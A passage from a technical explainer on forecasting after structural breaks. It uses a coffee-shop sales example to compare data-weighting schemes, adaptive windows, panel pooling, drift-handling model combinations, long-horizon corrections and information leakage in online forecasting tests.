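A short memory chosen this way does not prove that the level has changed. If one week's noise carries over to the next, recent sales help predict next week's sales even when the long-run average is constant. In a simulation with strong carry-over and no structural change, exponential weights reduced the MSFE by 33% relative to the plain average.

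The method also takes time to react to a break. Ten weeks after the rival opens, a one-year test period still includes 42 weeks from before the opening, when a long memory worked best. With a shorter test period, the method would respond sooner, but its choice would depend more on noise.

### Testing how far back the data agree

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* builds on a rule that Huang and Wang published in 2025 and uses the longest window that is consistent with recent data. For each candidate window, the method compares the fitted model with the models fitted to every shorter window. It rejects the candidate if the candidate's model does significantly worse than a shorter window's model on that shorter window's data.

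To set the threshold for "significantly worse", the method draws random samples from the shorter window, refits the model to each and records how much worse each refitted model does on the original data. The threshold is a high percentile of these differences, such as the 90th. When observations depend on their neighbours, the method draws blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones.

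For average coffee sales, the check compares two means. The threshold for a ten-week window is a difference of about 10 packs. If the noise averages out, the last 100 weeks average 98 packs and the last ten average 80, so the method rejects the full record. It accepts a 20-week window, whose average is 90. That leaves ten outdated weeks at full weight and gives an MSFE of 1.30, better than the 1.82 for the full record but worse than the 1.10 for the last ten weeks. To keep estimates stable, the method drops old data only when the evidence against them is clear.

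Its main advantage is that it works with measures of error other than squared error. The paper uses it to forecast the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, and the average loss on those days. The methods that minimise MSFE are not designed for these targets. In the paper's empirical test, the adaptive windows responded faster than fixed windows to the 2008 crisis and to COVID-19, and their forecasts had lower total error under the scoring rule. In the simulations, the new threshold often improved on Huang and Wang's, but not in every setting.

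With a panel of many series, a forecaster can also train a model to choose the window. In *Optimal starting point for time series forecasting*, Zhong, Ren and colleagues (2024) divided each training series into intervals and found which interval contained the starting point that gave the best forecasts. They then trained a model to predict that interval from features of a series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. On the M4 competition data and other real datasets, using data from the predicted starting point onward gave more accurate forecasts than using the complete series. The method picks the starting point to minimise forecast error, so that point need not coincide with a break.

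### A test on nine economies

Pesaran and colleagues tested their weights on real data from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. They forecast GDP growth from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Earlier research had found that the link between this gap and growth was unstable. The data began in 1979, and the rolling-origin back-test ran from 1994 to 2009, at horizons of one to four quarters.

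The table shows each method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) divided by the MSFE under equal weights, averaged equally across countries. The exponential weights use either each country's own discount rate or the average of the nine countries' rates.

| Method | One quarter ahead, 1994–2009 | Four quarters ahead, 1994–2009 | Four quarters ahead, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust weights, one break | 0.915 | 0.993 | 1.101 |
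| Robust weights, two breaks | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Average over windows | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Optimal weights, estimated breaks | 0.974 | 1.069 | 1.356 |
| Post-break data only | 1.191 | 1.074 | 1.329 |
| Exponential weights, country's own rate | 4.389 | 1.507 | 2.874 |
| Exponential weights, average rate | 0.924 | 2.024 | 2.750 |

Robust weights performed best overall, and methods that relied on estimated breaks did poorly. At every horizon, using only post-break data was worse than ignoring breaks. The country-specific exponential weights did worst one quarter ahead. Their rates came from the 40 quarters before the test began, and a rate that suited those years could be badly wrong later.

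The advantage of robust weights was modest, however, and shrank from 8.5% one quarter ahead to 2% or less at four quarters. Between 2001 and 2006, the one-break version was worse than equal weights at the longest horizon, and only averaging over windows gave a small but consistent improvement. The years from 2007 to 2009 account for 12 of the 64 quarters but more than half of the squared error, so the full-period figures depend heavily on one crisis.

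Pesaran and colleagues report that many of the improvements are statistically significant. Their test assumes that forecast errors are independent across countries, which is doubtful because all nine countries went through the same financial crisis, so the evidence is probably weaker than they report. The gap between robust weights and averaging over windows is surprising, because for a plain average the two methods weight the data in almost the same way.

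Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) tested forecasting models on 60 quarterly and monthly macroeconomic series. No model was consistently best, but in many cases modelling the breaks formally was important for good forecasts. The nine-economy result therefore does not justify ignoring break dates everywhere. It comes from one weak predictor and short quarterly records, in which break dates are especially hard to estimate.

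### Which breaks are worth modelling

Boot and Pick test whether a break is large enough for a forecast from post-break data to beat one from the whole record, whereas an ordinary break test checks for any change at all. Their null hypothesis is ζ = 1, where the two forecasts are equally accurate. When the forecaster knows the break date, this raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 7.00.

Ten weeks after the rival opened, the estimated fall in the coffee shop's sales would have to be nearly 18 packs to pass this test, compared with 13 for the ordinary test. When the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster may also date it wrongly, so the break has to be larger still before modelling it helps. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a short account of the same research, describes the break required as "very large".

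Boot and Pick applied the test to many monthly US economic and financial series. A standard test for an unknown break date found two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting. Modelling only the breaks that mattered gave a substantially lower average MSFE than modelling all the breaks the standard test found. This helps explain why Stock and Watson, in 1996, found unstable parameters in many economic series but little gain in accuracy from allowing for them.

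For a recent break, though, the 5% level may be too strict. Suppose coffee sales fell by 15 packs ten weeks ago, on a known date. Keeping all the data at full weight gives an MSFE 33% higher than using only the last ten weeks, yet the test would miss a fall of this size about two times in three. If nothing had changed, dropping the old data would raise the MSFE by only 9%. So when the chain already knows that a rival opened on a particular date, it should accept weaker evidence of a break than the 5% level requires. It should be more skeptical of a break that an algorithm found by searching a thousand series.

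## Applying weights in panels and machine-learning models

The weights described so far apply to an average or a small regression fitted to one series. The grocery chain is more likely to use a global model, such as boosted decision trees or a neural network, trained on every product in every shop. The chain can also weight old and new data in such a model by changing how much each training example's error counts.

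### Weights in the training loss

A model trains by adjusting its parameters to minimise a loss, such as the average squared error over its training examples. With weights, it minimises

weighted loss = (sum over examples of weight × loss) / (sum of the weights).

If the model is a single constant and the loss is squared error, the solution is the weighted average from the previous section.

In boosting, each new tree sorts the examples into groups called leaves and corrects the forecast in each leaf. For squared error, the correction is a weighted average of the leaf's remaining errors. Suppose one leaf holds the coffee shop's 90 weeks before the 20-pack fall and the ten weeks since. Equal weights move the leaf's forecast towards 98 packs, while the optimal weights for that fall move it towards 81.8. The weights also affect where the trees split.

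The scale of the weights can also matter. Libraries such as XGBoost compare the total weight in a leaf with fixed penalties and minimums, so dividing every weight by 100 can regularize the model far more strongly. Rescaling the weights so that they average one avoids this.

Training a neural network with weighted examples usually involves multiplying each example's loss by its weight before updating the network's parameters. Drawing examples with probability proportional to their weights has the same effect on average. But the weights may have no effect on a network large enough to fit every example perfectly, because a loss of zero is still zero after weighting.

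### Training windows that cross a break

Neural forecasters usually train on windows, each containing a lookback and the outcomes that followed it. The chain's weekly weights therefore have to be converted into one weight per window. Nixtla's NeuralForecast library averages the weekly weights over the forecast part of the window and ignores those in the lookback.

Suppose coffee sales fall from 100 packs to 80 after week 8, and the chain gives old weeks a weight of 0 and new weeks a weight of 1. With a lookback of four weeks and a horizon of four, the windows get these weights:

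| Lookback | Forecast part | Weight of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 (old) | Weeks 5–8 (old) | 0 |
| Weeks 2–5 (old) | Weeks 6–9 (one new) | 0.25 |
| Weeks 3–6 (old) | Weeks 7–10 (two new) | 0.5 |
| Weeks 4–7 (old) | Weeks 8–11 (three new) | 0.75 |
| Weeks 5–8 (old) | Weeks 9–12 (new) | 1 |
| Weeks 9–12 (new) | Weeks 13–16 (new) | 1 |

The window that starts in week 5 gets full weight, although the network learns from it that four normal weeks lead to a fall of 20 packs. For a lasting break, the chain would do better to give each window the lowest weight of any week in it.

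Nixtla designed the rule mainly for temporary anomalies, where it makes more sense. In a demonstration on airline passenger numbers, Nixtla halved the values for a long stretch, and giving that stretch a weight of zero made the forecasts more accurate. Giving isolated anomalies a weight of zero made the forecasts slightly less accurate. A twelve-month window with one zero-weighted month still has a weight of 0.92, and the anomalous month still counts in that window's loss.

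#### Leaving those windows out

*The DeepCAR Method* (Jungbluth and Lederer, 2023) adapts DeepAR, a recurrent neural network that forecasts a probability distribution, to train only on windows without a changepoint. It finds the changepoints before training, draws windows at random and redraws any that contain one. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data.

| Data | Ordinary DeepAR | Breaks marked by hand | Breaks detected automatically |
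|---|---|---|---|
| Filter pollution in a shredding machine | 147.8 | 112.7 | 117.8 |
| Football goal differences | 25.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| One-year US Treasury rate | 5.93 | 5.37 | 5.61 |
| Simulated series | 5.77 | 5.40 | 5.62 |

On the pollution data, with breaks marked by hand, the same change improved a Transformer, another type of neural network, by only 5%. Jungbluth and Lederer don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

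The last hand-marked filter change came at hour 7,100 of 10,200, and the test data made up a fifth of the record. If the test data were the final fifth, they contained no marked break. The improvement would then come from better forecasts between breaks, because the network was no longer being trained to fit the jumps.

DeepCAR still gives full weight to windows from every old regime. This suits a machine whose readings reset after each service, provided the network can infer the current level from its lookback window. Full weighting doesn't help when an old relationship, such as the response to discounts, no longer holds.

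The method also needs long stretches without breaks. Jungbluth and Lederer limit windows to half the shortest gap between changepoints. For the coffee shop, the shortest gap is the 15 weeks of roadworks, so the limit is eight weeks. A network that uses 52 weeks of data to forecast the next 13 needs 65-week windows, so after a lasting break it would have no complete window from the new regime for over a year.

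### When a panel makes old data unnecessary

Other shops can supply new data much sooner. Suppose *N* shops have the same average sales, the same break and independent noise, and the chain forecasts all of them with one pooled average. Pooling divides the estimation variance by *N* but leaves the bias from old data unchanged. In units of the noise variance, using all the weeks adds *b*²λ² + 1/(*NT*) to the forecast error, and using only the new weeks adds 1/(*N*(*T* − *T*_b)). Keeping the old data at full weight is therefore better only if

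λ² < 1/(*N* *T*_b(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this rule ten weeks after the break, with 90 old weeks per shop, and shows how the threshold rises again when two of the assumptions change.

| Data and model | Threshold λ | Fall above which old data do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shop, one average | 0.33 | 6.7 packs |
| 10 shops, one average | 0.11 | 2.1 packs |
| 100 shops, one average | 0.033 | 0.67 packs |
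| 100 shops, noise correlated at 0.25 | 0.17 | 3.4 packs |
| 100 shops, regression with 100 parameters | about 0.33 | about 6.7 packs |

With a hundred independent shops, a 5-pack fall is enough for the old data to make the forecasts worse. The MSFE is 400.4 packs squared using only the new weeks and 420.3 using all the weeks, old and new. For a single shop, using all the weeks was better.

Flexible models need more data because they estimate more than an average. In a linear regression where every coefficient may change, the estimation variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so estimating a hundred parameters offsets the advantage of having a hundred shops. Boosted trees and neural networks don't follow such a simple formula, but they also need many examples. Adding shops also can't supply data for seasons that haven't occurred since the change. If the rival opened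 in March, the ten weeks of new data don't include Christmas for any shop.

Shocks that shops share limit how much each extra shop helps, as they do when the chain estimates when a break happened. At a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of shops would lower the threshold only to about 3.3 packs.

Breaks can also differ in size. If sales fell by 20 packs at one shop and by 2 at another, neither shop's new sales can be used to estimate the other's new level. A chain that estimates each level separately again has ten new weeks of data per shop and a threshold of 6.7 packs. It should keep all the old data for shops with no break.

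#### Correcting old data with the panel

Shops usually have different average sales, but a common event may lower them all by a similar amount. The chain can then estimate the average fall across a hundred shops, subtract it from each shop's sales in every old week, and average each shop's full record. If the falls are equal and the noise is independent, the estimated fall has a standard error of 0.67 packs. The MSFE is then about 404, lower than the 436 from the optimal weights for a single shop with a 20-pack fall.

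This correction beats using each shop's last ten weeks even if the falls differ between shops, as long as the standard deviation of the falls is below about 6.6 packs.

### Pooled, individual or something between

The chain must also decide how much weight to give each shop's own data in its forecast. Suppose that after a break, the shops' true levels vary around the chain's average with a standard deviation of 10 packs. Using the chain's average for every shop adds about 100 to the MSFE, while using the average of each shop's ten weeks since the break adds 40. A blend with 71% weight on the shop's own average adds about 29. After a year at the new level, that weight should rise to 93%.

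Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, describe the same trade-off for linear regressions. The estimation variance of individual forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, and that of pooled forecasts in proportion to 1/(*NT*), but pooled forecasts are biased if the series' coefficients differ. In a large panel, tests for equal coefficients can detect differences too small to matter, much as break tests find breaks too small to be worth modelling. Kutta and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval for the difference in error between pooled and individual forecasts. The interval allows for noise that is correlated across series and over time, but it requires predictors that are independent of the noise, so past sales cannot be used as predictors.

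In *Forecasting with panel data*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026) compare pooled and individual forecasts with several ways of combining them. One of these, an empirical Bayes method, gives the pooled estimate more weight when the series' coefficients appear similar.

In forecasts of house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, pooling lowered the average MSFE by 8% compared with individual forecasts, although individual forecasts did better when the predictors were close to their averages. In forecasts of inflation in 187 categories of consumer prices, individual forecasts were the worst method for 44% of categories and pooled forecasts for 40%. Empirical Bayes beat individual forecasts for over 90% of the areas and 98% of the categories, and was almost never the worst method.

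Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann assume stable coefficients, so their results don't measure performance after a break. But a break leaves each series with fewer relevant observations, so data from other series should be more useful.

#### Common breaks in stock returns

In *Break Risk*, Smith and Timmermann (2020) forecast monthly returns on American stocks, using data on 24,743 stocks from 1926 to 2015. They use all the stocks together to estimate shared break dates, when the relationship between returns and a predictor changed. Each stock then gets its own intercept and slope for the new regime.

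Soon after a break, those estimates rest on very little data. Smith and Timmermann therefore reduce the estimation variance by using prior beliefs that pull each slope towards zero. Their influence fades as new returns arrive. Including a common market factor to account for shared shocks lowered the average correlation between stocks from 0.82 to 0.16.

With the dividend-price ratio as the predictor, the panel method detected eight breaks in 90 years. A method that examined each stock separately detected no break in 82% of the stocks. In a test that imitated real-time use, the panel method detected every break within three to eight months.

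Its forecasts of the overall market beat several alternatives, including the historical average, a rolling window, a panel model without breaks and a single-series model with breaks. Its out-of-sample R-squared was more than 0.5 percentage points higher than that of each alternative, a small but useful improvement for stock returns. In the 2018 version of *Break Risk*, the method forecast 24 to 26 of 30 industry portfolios significantly better than the benchmarks, and none significantly worse.

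The advantage was uneven, since the 2020 model did worse than the historical average from December 1990 to April 2000. The test also involves some hindsight, because the priors draw on research published between 1999 and 2009, which wasn't available to a forecaster in 1936.

Assuming that all series break on the same dates is a strong assumption for a grocery chain, where a rival may affect only a few shops. Smith (2019) lets a break affect only some series, and estimates how widely and how quickly it spreads. In later work on inflation in 20 American industries, Smith sorts series into groups that share coefficients and lets the groups change at each break. This model took four months to detect a break in autumn 2009, while the alternative took nine. In simulations, pooling all the series gave biased estimates and treating them separately gave imprecise ones, while grouping largely avoided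 both problems.

### Letting recent errors choose between two models

A chain without a reliable break date can train one model on the full history and another on recent data, then combine their forecasts. *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Godahewa and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways of updating the combination after every observation. Both methods use LightGBM and train the recent model on the last 200 observations of each series.

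Error Contribution Weighting looks at the latest forecast from each model:

weight on the recent model = (full-history model's squared error) / (sum of both squared errors).

Suppose the coffee shop sells 78 packs when the full-history model forecast 96 and the recent model forecast 84. The squared errors are 324 and 36, so the recent model gets 90% of the weight for the next forecast and the full-history model gets 10%. If the shop then sells 98 packs against the same two forecasts, the recent model's weight drops to 2%. With noise of 20 packs, one week's errors are weak evidence of which model is better, so the chain should average the errors over several weeks.

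Gradient Descent Weighting makes smaller adjustments. Both weights start at 0.5, and after each outcome,

new weight = old weight + 0.01 × 2 × (that model's forecast) × (outcome − combined forecast).

If the combined forecast was too low, both weights rise, and the weight on the higher forecast rises more. The weights don't have to add up to one, so they can also correct a bias that both models share. The printed algorithm uses the squared error instead of the signed error, which would make the weights rise after every mistake when sales are positive. The size of each change also depends on the units of sales. With forecasts of 100 packs, an error of 20 packs would change a weight by 40, so the chain would first have to rescale sales to around one, which would reduce the change to 0.004.

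Liu and colleagues also give newer observations more weight when they train the two models. They train one version of each model with exponential weights and another with linear weights, then average the combined forecasts from the four possible pairings.

They tested the methods on three simulated datasets, each with 2,000 series of 2,000 observations. Series in the "sudden" set switch from one simulated path to another, those in the "incremental" set move steadily between them, and those in the "gradual" set alternate at random, with the new path becoming more frequent. Each method forecast the last 350 observations one step ahead and was refitted every 50 steps. The twelve baselines were plain and weighted LightGBM models, two autoregressions and exponential smoothing, each trained on either all the data or the last 200 observations. The table shows the average root mean squared error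 for selected methods.

| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, all data, equal weights | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| LightGBM, last 200, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM, all data, exponential weights | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Best statistical baseline | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Error Contribution Weighting | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gradient Descent Weighting | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

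Exponential weights alone reduced the error of LightGBM trained on all the data by 20% to 28%. Gradient Descent Weighting did better, beating the best baseline by 26% on sudden drift, 35% on incremental drift and 9% on gradual drift.

These gains may not carry over to real sales. Liu and colleagues say both paths come from the same autoregressive process, with different starting values and random seeds. If the coefficients were also the same, a sudden switch between them would make the series jump but would not permanently change the relationship the model has to learn.

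The results for exponential weights are also odd, because adding data more than 200 steps old lowered the error on sudden drift from 0.84 to 0.74. Those data should hardly matter. Each observation counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so an observation 200 steps old has less than a billionth of the newest one's weight. Different tuning could explain the drop, as could LightGBM's minimum number of examples per leaf, which counts examples regardless of their weight.

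The approach suits frequent data with low noise and quick feedback, so it is a poor fit for thirteen-week sales forecasts.

### Learning which past periods to reuse

When drift follows a pattern, such as the seasons, data from a year ago may be more useful than data from last month, so weights that fall with age may give the most weight to the wrong data. In *DDG-DA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) train a separate model to predict which past data will resemble the next period.

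In their stock-market example, a forecaster refits every month on the previous two years of data. For each past refit, the weighting model does the following:

1. It reads a summary of the two years of data and assigns a weight to each observation.
2. A linear regression fits the weighted data.
3. The regression forecasts the following month, and its error shows how good the weights were.
4. The weighting model adjusts its own parameters to reduce that error.

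Li and colleagues use a linear regression in the second step because it has an exact solution, (*X*ᵀ*QX*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Qy*, where *X* holds the predictors, *y* the outcomes and *Q* the weights. With this solution, they can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error. They trained the weighting model on refits from 2011 to 2015, then used it to set weights for refits from 2016 to 2020. A forecaster could then use those weights to train any model.

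They compared this with rolling refits that used equal or exponentially declining weights. With LightGBM as the forecasting model, mean absolute error on electricity load, in normalised units, was 0.188 with equal weights, 0.184 with exponential weights and 0.162 with learned weights. On solar radiation, the errors were 21.8, 21.7 and 18.8. But the benefit depended on the forecasting model. With one recurrent network, the electricity error fell only from 0.1224 with exponential weights to 0.1217 with learned weights.

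Electricity use and sunlight are favourable cases for the method because they have strong daily and yearly cycles. Li and colleagues assume that the pattern of drift stays the same, and they don't expect the method to handle unpredictable drift. It might learn that last December is a good guide to this one, but when a rival first arrives, it has no earlier example to learn from. It also needs a long history of refits, so it suits an established chain better than a new one.

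### Treating abrupt changes as noise

A network may forecast better if it learns less from unpredictable jumps. In *Deep Imbalanced Time-series Forecasting via Local Discrepancy Density*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that rare jumps account for a large share of the training loss. Networks eventually memorise these jumps, which makes forecasts of new data worse.

Their method, ReLD, first measures the change inside each training window:

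discrepancy = (lookback mean − outcome mean) / √(lookback variance/*L* + outcome variance/*H*).

It then estimates how common each discrepancy is in the training data and weights each window in proportion to that frequency. Large changes that happen often, such as a daily peak, can therefore keep a high weight.

For the coffee shop, a window with 52 weeks at 100 packs followed by 13 weeks at 80 has a discrepancy of about 3.2. If most windows are stable and the noise is normally distributed, this window gets about 0.5% of the weight of a window with no change, before any smoothing of the frequencies. Windows entirely before or after the break keep their full weight. ReLD works like a softer version of DeepCAR that needs no break dates.

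Park and colleagues tested it with twelve neural networks on eight datasets, including electricity transformer temperatures, weather and air quality. It lowered mean squared error by 10.1% on average. On one of the transformer datasets, the reduction was 24% for an older recurrent network but only 2% for FEDformer, the most accurate network they tested there. They report larger gains on datasets with more abrupt changes.

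More recent work keeps the idea but identifies and handles difficult examples differently. The *Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification* (2026) gives less weight to examples that are hard to predict, on the grounds that networks learn clean examples before they memorise noisy ones. According to the paper, a standard method for training on noisy data can make time series models worse unless it is adapted. *DropoutTS* (2026) leaves the loss unweighted and instead varies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, according to how noisy each example appears.

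This approach suits sensor faults, panic buying and other disruptions that are unlikely to help with future forecasts. It can make forecasts worse soon after a lasting break. Ten weeks after the rival opens, every training window that contains sales at the new level also contains the fall, so ReLD would reduce the influence of the only data on current conditions. The chain would need to adjust the old data for the fall before applying ReLD, or use a model with much shorter windows.

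Rare changes can also be predictable. *IMRouter* (2026) reports that three forecasting methods generally had larger errors on less common patterns. It adds that a rare pattern can be smooth and recurring, and that simple measures, such as the difference between a window's input and output, miss much of what makes patterns differ. Coffee sales peak only once a year, at Christmas, so ReLD could down-weight the peak as if it were noise. The chain can prevent this by exempting known holidays and promotions.

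## What a long horizon changes

The chain can only weight training examples it already has, and at a long horizon the most useful ones arrive late. A direct thirteen-week model can't learn from an example until all thirteen weeks of outcomes are known. Zhao and Shen (2025) call this wait the feedback delay in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*.

### Waiting for the answers

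Suppose the chain's network has a lookback of 52 weeks and the chain refits it every 13 weeks. After the rival opens, the waits are:

| First new training data | Weeks after the break | Longest wait until a refit uses it |
|---|---|---|
| One complete thirteen-week target | 13 | 26 |
| One pair with both lookback and target after the break | 65 | 78 |

In general, the waits are *H* and *L* + *H* periods, plus up to *r* periods until the next refit. An alarm based on one-week errors may well go off in week 8, before the chain has any complete targets from the new regime. Adding shops doesn't shorten the wait, because a hundred shops with the same break still have no complete targets in week 12 and get all hundred in week 13.

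With a lookback of eight weeks instead of 52, the first entirely new pair arrives sooner, after 21 weeks, but the network's input no longer includes last year's Christmas. A recursive model trains on one-week-ahead targets, so it gets its first new target after one week and its first entirely new pair after 53. But it has to feed its own forecasts back in to reach week thirteen.

A plain average has no such delay, because it uses one estimate of the level for every horizon. The delay matters most when the model has to relearn a relationship, such as how sales in one quarter depend on sales the year before.

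A long horizon also slows down any method that chooses weights or windows by their past errors. Ten weeks after the break, the chain can score ten one-week-ahead forecasts made since then, but no thirteen-week-ahead ones. With monthly data, a 24-month horizon and a 36-month lookback, the first pair containing only post-break data takes five years to complete, and by then another break may have made it out of date.

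### Breaks inside the horizon

No refit or weighting can protect a forecast from a break that comes after the forecast date. If the chance of a break is *p* in each period, the chance of at least one within the horizon is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*H*.

At 1% a month, that is 3% over three months, 21% over 24 months and 45% over five years.

For example, suppose each break raises or lowers weekly coffee sales by 20 packs with equal probability. Future breaks then add 96 to the MSFE of a forecast 24 months ahead, on top of 400 from the usual noise. Estimating the current level from only ten weeks of sales adds another 40. Better training data can reduce this estimation error but not the error from future breaks, and the prediction intervals have to allow for both.

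*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines the 2021 surge in American inflation by forecasting each month of that year using only data up to December 2020. A standard time series model fitted to the whole record since 1960 predicted about 3.5%, while actual inflation averaged 6.93%. Break tests could not detect the break because it had not yet produced any data, and models that adapt to new regimes had the same problem.

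Stevanović adjusted the forecasts using data from the 1970s. One method was an intercept correction, which adds a constant, usually based on past errors, to a model's forecasts. The corrections were the errors that the same kind of model would have made in 1978 and early 1979, and they raised the average forecast to 6.83%. Another method gave more weight to observations from periods when oil price growth was closer to that of December 2020, so the 1970s counted for more. Stevanović reports that these methods also beat unadjusted models on eight other price indices.

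The 6.83% forecast was nearly perfect partly because of hindsight. Stevanović chose the 1978 episode partly because it resembled early 2021, which a forecaster in December 2020 had not yet seen. Stevanović published unusually high forecasts using the 1970s analogy in May 2021, but by then monthly inflation had already passed an annual rate of 6%. If inflation had stayed near 3.5%, the corrected forecast would have missed by 3.3 points, almost as much as the uncorrected one actually did.

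#### What a correction costs if the break never comes

The chain faces the same choice when it hears that a rival might open. Suppose the opening would lower sales by 20 packs and has a 20% chance of happening before the forecast week. Ignoring the rival adds 80 to the MSFE on average. Forecasting 80 packs, as if the opening were certain, adds 320. Lowering the forecast to 96, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, adds 64. Under squared error, the full correction beats no correction only if the opening is more likely than not.

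A forecast of 96 is of little use to the person ordering the coffee, because sales will average either 100 without the rival or 80 with it. It is more practical to give a forecast for each case, with its probability, and a rule for switching between them when the rival signs a lease.

The chain can estimate the size of the correction from other shops. The software package *postshock* estimates a shock's effect from "donor" series that went through a similar one, whereas ordinary intercept corrections need an error in the series itself (*postshock*, 2026). If earlier openings reduced sales at other shops by 18 packs on average, with a standard deviation of 6 between shops, the chain can subtract 18 from its forecasts for the weeks after the opening. This lowers the expected squared bias from 360 to 36 before the shop has made any sales under the new conditions.

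### Correcting forecasts soon after a break

After a break, the chain can correct its forecasts until there is enough data to refit. According to *postshock*, Clements and Hendry showed in 1996 that intercept corrections reduce bias but can increase the variance of the errors. Chevillon found in 2016 that the benefit at long horizons depends on the horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

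The effect of a bias correction depends on where the chain applies it. One example is the coffee model that closes half of the gap to 100 packs each week. Ten weeks after sales fall to 80, its one-week forecasts have been 11 packs too high on average. Subtracting 11 from only the final thirteen-week forecast lowers it from 100 to 89, while subtracting 11 at every step of the recursion lowers it to 78. The table compares these corrected forecasts with two simpler ones.

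| Thirteen-week-ahead forecast | MSFE with no break | MSFE ten weeks after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 400 | 800 |
| Correct the final forecast only | 414 | 495 |
| Correct every step | 456 | 460 |
| Repeat the latest week's sales | 800 | 800 |
| Repeat the average of the last ten weeks | 440 | 440 |

Correcting every step removes nearly all the bias, but it also doubles any noise in the estimated correction, so it adds more error when nothing has changed. The ten-week average does best after the break, but in a real shop it would discard whatever else the model has learned, such as the Christmas peak, which a correction would keep.

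Repeating the latest value is the simplest differenced forecast. *Forecasting* notes that differenced forecasts have less bias after a shift but more variance. *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry, 2022) recommends smoothing such naive forecasts, which keeps much of their ability to adapt and reduces the added variance, especially at longer horizons. In the table, smoothing accounts for the difference between 800 and 440. The paper reports large reductions in persistent forecast failure for UK productivity and US Treasury yields.

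Extending the latest change is much riskier with noisy data. If the chain took the difference between the last two weeks of coffee sales and projected it forward for thirteen weeks, its typical error would be over 380 packs, while the product sells only 100 packs a week.

Damping limits this kind of damage by shrinking the trend a little at each step. Suppose a model wrongly extrapolates the fall in sales as a decline of 2 packs a week. Without damping, the forecast drops by 26 packs over thirteen weeks. If the first weekly drop is instead 1.8 packs and each later one is 90% of the one before, the total drop is 13 packs. But if the decline is real, the damped forecast is 13 packs too high by week thirteen.

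Corrections based on past errors also depend on errors continuing in the same direction. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated two processes and, halfway through the sample, weakened the carry-over from one period to the next. The corrections lowered the MSFE by about 26% over the whole sample but raised it by 11% to 21% after the change. When the carry-over became stronger instead, they lowered the MSFE after the change by 38% to 45%.

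One safeguard is to apply only part of the correction. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, train a small network to correct the output of a frozen forecaster and multiply its corrections by a small number, δ. They prove that this lowers the average squared error if

0 < δ < 2 × average of (error × correction) / average of (correction²),

where the error is the outcome minus the original forecast. So the corrections must tend to have the same sign as the errors they are meant to fix. The proof doesn't guarantee that they will still do so after the next break.

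### How online tests used answers too early

Online learning updates a network after every new observation instead of waiting for a scheduled refit. Several early results looked excellent because the tests did not account for the delay between making a forecast and observing the outcome.

*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) uses a four-step horizon to illustrate the mistake of testing a model on values it has already trained on. At time 10, the model takes the values from times 3 to 7 as input and "forecasts" times 8 to 11, although times 8 to 10 have already happened. At time 11, it trains on all four outcomes. At time 12, it is scored on times 9 to 12, although it has already trained on the values for times 9 to 11. With a horizon of 48, the model would already have trained on 47 of the 48 values used to score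 it.

To measure this effect, Zhao and Shen updated three networks in two ways, using either the latest example whose target was complete or the example from the previous time step, whose target was still mostly in the future and so leaked future values. Mean squared error was 107% higher on average without the leak. On electricity transformer data recorded every 15 minutes, at a horizon of 24 steps, the error of one network, OneNet, rose from 0.173 to 1.335. The leak also changed which network looked best, from PatchTST, a Transformer network, to OneNet.

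Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to changes in the data during the delay. That can only be part of the reason, because the leaked example contained all but one of the values the network was about to forecast. Leakage may still be a problem, since Liang and colleagues say that recent methods for adapting forecasters after deployment still rely on future values to varying degrees.

### Learning while the answers are missing

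Four recent methods respect the delay and try to get something useful out of the newest data anyway.

DSOF, from Lau and colleagues, combines a large network with a small one that corrects it. A "slow stream" retrains both on recent examples with complete targets. A "fast stream" updates only the small network, using the newest observation and filling in the values still missing with the large network's forecasts. On hourly data from electrical transformers with a 48-hour horizon, PatchTST's error was 6.57 without updates, 5.72 with plain delayed updates, and 4.47 with DSOF. Removing the small network from DSOF lowered the error further, to 3.57. With another Transformer model, on electricity-use data, DSOF raised the error by 22%.

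In *Act Now*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also fill in missing targets with the model's newer forecasts. On mobile network traffic, forecasting 24 hours ahead, their method's error was 2.55, compared with 3.05 for a model without updates and 10.4 for FSNet. FSNet is an older online method that lost its advantage once they removed the leak. Their headline improvements of 28.4% and 19.5% are about twice as large as they should be, because each adds together the improvements over two different competitors. The 28.4%, for example, is 14.5% plus 13.9%.

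Filling in the targets this way has a weakness after a lasting break. After one week at 80 packs, the coffee model forecasts 90, 95 and 97.5 for the next three weeks. Training on those numbers would reinforce the model's tendency to predict a recovery.

PROCEED, Zhao and Shen's method, doesn't invent targets. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the network on the latest complete example.
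2. It summarises that example and the current lookback as two lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other to estimate how conditions have changed.
3. A second network turns the difference into multipliers for the forecaster's parameters.
4. The adjusted forecaster makes its forecast, and the multipliers are then discarded.

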